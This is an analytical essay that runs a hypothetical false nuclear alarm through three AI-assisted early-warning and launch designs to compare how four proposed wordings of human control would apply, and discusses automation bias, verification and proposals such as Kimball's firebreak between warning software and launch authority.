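In this hypothetical case, a nuclear-armed state has just updated the software in its early-warning network. One night the network reports four missiles heading for the capital. There are no missiles, but nobody knows that yet. If the report were true, the first warhead would land in ten minutes. The leader must either order a launch before then or wait.

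The state might have any of three designs:

- Software merges the satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate, here a 96 per cent probability of attack. An officer has two minutes to confirm or reject it.
- Software ranks four possible responses for the leader. It puts an immediate launch first and waiting last.
- A system launches without a human order if it loses contact with the leadership. Six minutes into the alarm, a power failure cuts the line.

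| Design | 2022 pledge | Russian formula | Zero draft | Delegations' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging sensor data | Allowed if the officer controls the result | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Ranking options | Allowed if people control the ranking | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Launch without a human order | Excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded |

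### Merging the sensor data

Only the 2022 pledge clearly covers this step, because a probability of attack informs the decision. Whether the design complies depends on what the officer can do in two minutes. The officer has control if they can open the separate feeds, see that the radar shows nothing when it should have picked up the missiles by now, and mark the warning as unconfirmed, and if the leader hears that before anything else. An officer who sees only the figure of 96 per cent has nothing to compare it with. Pressing "confirm" would then count as involvement but not as control, and the pledge requires both.

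The pledge lets each government decide which actions are "critical", so a sponsor could avoid this result by deciding that the merging is not. That would be hard to defend here, because all of the leader's information about the attack comes from the merged estimate.

The officer's task would be difficult even with good access. Su and colleagues describe the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI model gets from its input to its conclusion. They also note that there have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data for training such a system. The software that produced the 96 per cent figure would have learned about missile attacks almost entirely from simulations or other substitutes. But faster processing could give leaders more time. Better software might have spotted the error in the first minute, so a rule that kept all such software out of early warning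 would not necessarily make this state safer.

The Russian formula would be demanding if it applied to warning. If an officer rejected the estimate and it still reached the leader unchanged, the officer's involvement would hardly be "decisive". But Russia could answer that the leader's involvement is the decisive one, and its report singles out control by the top military and political leadership.

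The original Russian, which Kommersant quotes, leaves it slightly unclear whether "decisive" applies to both "involvement" and "judgment". The adjective agrees only with "involvement", but Russian allows one adjective to modify two nouns in this way, so Russia may have meant both. On the narrower reading, a person's involvement must be decisive, while that person's judgment need only be present.

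The zero draft allows this design because the warheads are locked, the crews are waiting for an order, and people control the weapons, though with bad information. The delegations' proposal also allows it, because the leader still decides. A critic could argue that control is not "effective" if the person exercising it relies on false information from a machine. But false information can also come from a human spy or a faulty telephone, and governments are unlikely to accept that every intelligence failure breaks a promise of human control.

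### Ranking the leader's options

The ranking software starts from a 96 per cent probability of attack. If an attack is almost certainly under way, waiting means losing any missiles that the warheads destroy on the ground, so an immediate launch gets the highest score. The calculation may be faultless, but it rests on a false premise. The leader sees four ranked options, but not that waiting would rank first if the probability of attack were much lower.

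The 2022 pledge covers the ranking for the same reason it covers the merged estimate. The state would comply if its officers had chosen the criteria, could reorder the list, and could tell the leader how much depends on the warning being true. If nobody can do any of this in the time available, people are involved in the advice but do not control it.

Only Russia uses the word "judgment", and it matters more here than anywhere else in the example. A leader who just touches the first item on a screen has presumably not exercised judgment, but Russia does not say how much weighing is enough, or whether the leader must consider an option that the software ranked low. A leader who reads the list for thirty seconds and agrees with it has arguably exercised judgment. The question does not arise under the zero draft or the delegations' proposal, since neither covers advice as such.

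A proposal published in July 2026 would go further than all four. Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that leaders with little time could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. He wants states not to use AI-assisted software to select targets, either for nuclear war plans or for "adaptive" targeting, which is the choice of new targets once nuclear weapons are in use. Software could still rank broad courses of action, such as waiting or calling the adversary, but it could not propose targets. Governments would need to agree on what counts as AI-assisted, which is a narrower problem than defining control.

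Armed forces are already using AI in related work. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The testimony concerned analysing large data streams, and the passage Kimball quotes does not mention ranking options for a president.

### Launching without a human order

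When the power fails in the sixth minute, the automatic system cannot distinguish a failed communications line from a destroyed capital, so it launches even though the leader is alive and had decided to wait.

The state's best defence is that a human did decide when the leader switched the system on, perhaps months earlier, knowing the conditions under which it would fire. The 2022 pledge leaves little room for this argument because it requires human involvement in executing the decision, and nobody takes part in this launch when it happens. The zero draft also leaves little room for it because "at all times" includes the minutes after the line fails, when no person has control of the weapons.

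The defence is stronger against the delegations' proposal, which covers only decisions on use. The state could claim that the leader made the only decision in advance and the machine only carried it out. The word "always" counts against this claim, but only if the launch itself is a decision. Russia could use the same defence for its own formula, but it would then have to explain how its top leadership keeps "strict control" of a system designed to act when that leadership cannot be reached.

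A small change to the design makes it less certain how all four formulas apply. Suppose a crew in a bunker has one minute to stop the launch, and the missiles go if the crew does nothing. The crew is usually described as "on the loop", because it can halt an automated action that would otherwise proceed without it. The state could now say that people have control, are involved and may exercise judgement at the time of the launch. American policy requires a human "in the loop" for executing the president's decisions. That phrase is stricter here than "control" and would exclude the design more clearly, because the system completes the launch without anyone acting.

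None of the wordings would prevent the simplest disaster in the example, in which the line holds and the leader believes the warning and orders a launch in the eighth minute. A person would still have controlled the decision, and people would have carried it out. The 2022 pledge comes closest to helping, because it might have put a better-informed officer between the software and the leader. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", and also wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation.

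### Approval without judgement

Critics object that a person who merely approves a machine's output may satisfy the wording without exercising any judgement. The officer who confirms the 96 per cent and the leader who takes the first option are examples. Kimball links the problem to automation bias, which he describes as the tendency of decision-makers under stress to trust advanced computers over their own judgement. If the tendency is strong, including a human in the process adds less protection than it seems to.

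The strength of automation bias in a nuclear command post is uncertain. Kimball names the danger but cites no experiment that measures it. Researchers could test for it by showing two groups of officers the same simulated alerts, giving only one group a warning aid that is usually right, and counting the false alarms each group passes on. A higher count in the group with the aid would be evidence of the bias.

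Even a clear result would be hard to apply to real nuclear officers. Participants in a simulation know that nobody will die. They see many alerts in an afternoon, while a watch officer may serve for years without a serious one. Participants may also work alone, while the officer has colleagues and separate sensors. Long training might make officers more suspicious of a machine than participants are, but fear and a ten-minute limit might make them more likely to defer to it.

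In the best-known real case of a person rejecting a machine's warning, Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a Soviet warning system in 1983. Su and colleagues describe the system, which had malfunctioned, as partially automated. Petrov's decision counts against the claim that a human in the process makes no difference, but one case cannot show how often other officers would have done the same. An officer could also be wrong to disbelieve a warning. Su and colleagues note that states fear both false alarms and false negatives, in which a real attack goes unnoticed, and that both fears can drive them to automate more.

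Another reply is to strengthen the wording with the delegations' "effective" or with "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons. According to an unofficial translation cited by the Arms Control Association, Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons with AI, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" or "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define these terms. Yet it later used "involvement" and "judgment", which are equally undefined, in its own national report.

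States could instead write rules about procedure. According to Su and colleagues, the talks on autonomous weapons have emphasised accountability, judgement and the capacity to intervene, though governments interpret these differently. For the officer in the example, the practical questions are whether the officer can see the radar data separately, whether a rejection changes what the leader hears, and who answers for the result. A government could also plant false alarms in exercises and record how many its officers catch. It could do all this without an agreed definition of control. It would learn more about its officers this way than from any laboratory study, though it might not share the results.

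### Checking from outside

The other main objection is that nobody outside a government can tell whether it keeps its promise. Arms control usually deals with things that other states can see or count. Kimball, for instance, argues that states could check a freeze on missile launchers from a distance with their own intelligence. They could not check a rule about who controls a warning program this way, because two states could have identical silos, bunkers and cables even if only one of them let its officers overrule the software.

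Recent proposals would mostly have governments disclose more. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 urged the nuclear-weapon States to publish policies on human control. Kimball would build on it by having nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools in their command systems, and on their safeguards, to a standing group of governmental experts. The group would discuss the dangers and consider further limits. In the hypothetical case, its members could ask whether an officer can reject a merged estimate, which is a far better question than whether the state maintains human control.

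The experts would still depend on what each state chose to report, and they would have to make sure that the reports covered the same things. Su and colleagues find that in China the term "nuclear command, control and communications" refers primarily to software and applications for the technical systems of command and control. The American definition includes infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. Both governments could therefore report truthfully that people control "the system" while referring to different things.

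Even declarations that require no reporting have been hard to retain. The original 2023 draft of a US-led political declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control that closely followed the 2022 pledge, but Kimball notes that the published version omits it.

A different idea is to exchange information about failures. BASIC's *Envisioning Future Pathways for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) gathers scenarios from early-career specialists. In one favourable scenario, set in the mid-2030s, states publicly reaffirm meaningful human control, treat AI as a fallible support tool, and voluntarily share information on system failures, misclassifications and cyber incidents. After the false alarm in the example, the state would warn others that a software update had caused a false report of four missiles. An adversary with similar software could then look for the same fault.

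But an adversary could also use such a report to learn how to fool the system. A state might share only old or harmless failures, and nobody could tell what it had held back. The participants were imagining a future they would like to see, not drafting an agreement for governments to sign.

Governments have some experience of related measures. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a compendium for the UN's disarmament research institute, draws on more than 100 official documents to catalogue states' proposals from 2015 to 2024. The nuclear-weapon States and some others have proposed hotlines, data exchanges and nuclear risk reduction centres, which could also carry reports of software failures. Opatowski finds that transparency is among the most discussed subjects for all states, but that they disagree about what it should focus on. She does not assess which proposals would work.

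Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising, then support general principles with safety standards, reliability tests and oversight. Talks could take place in the summits on responsible military AI or in working groups on the conditions for disarmament. The result would be more specific than another promise of control. However, Kimball reports that the summits lack American, Russian and Chinese support, and the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle. According to Kommersant, Moscow considers it too early for an international agreement limiting military AI and wants to examine first how existing law applies.

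Kimball's "firebreak" would be the easiest proposal to verify, at least in principle, because an inspector can check for a physical connection more easily than assess human judgement. He wants AI for early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority, so that no error in the software can start a launch by itself. But few governments would let a foreign inspector into a nuclear command post, and a wireless link or a second cable could escape notice. Even complete separation would not by itself rule out a separate system that fires when it loses contact with the leadership, and it would not stop a leader from ordering a launch after reading a false estimate on a screen.
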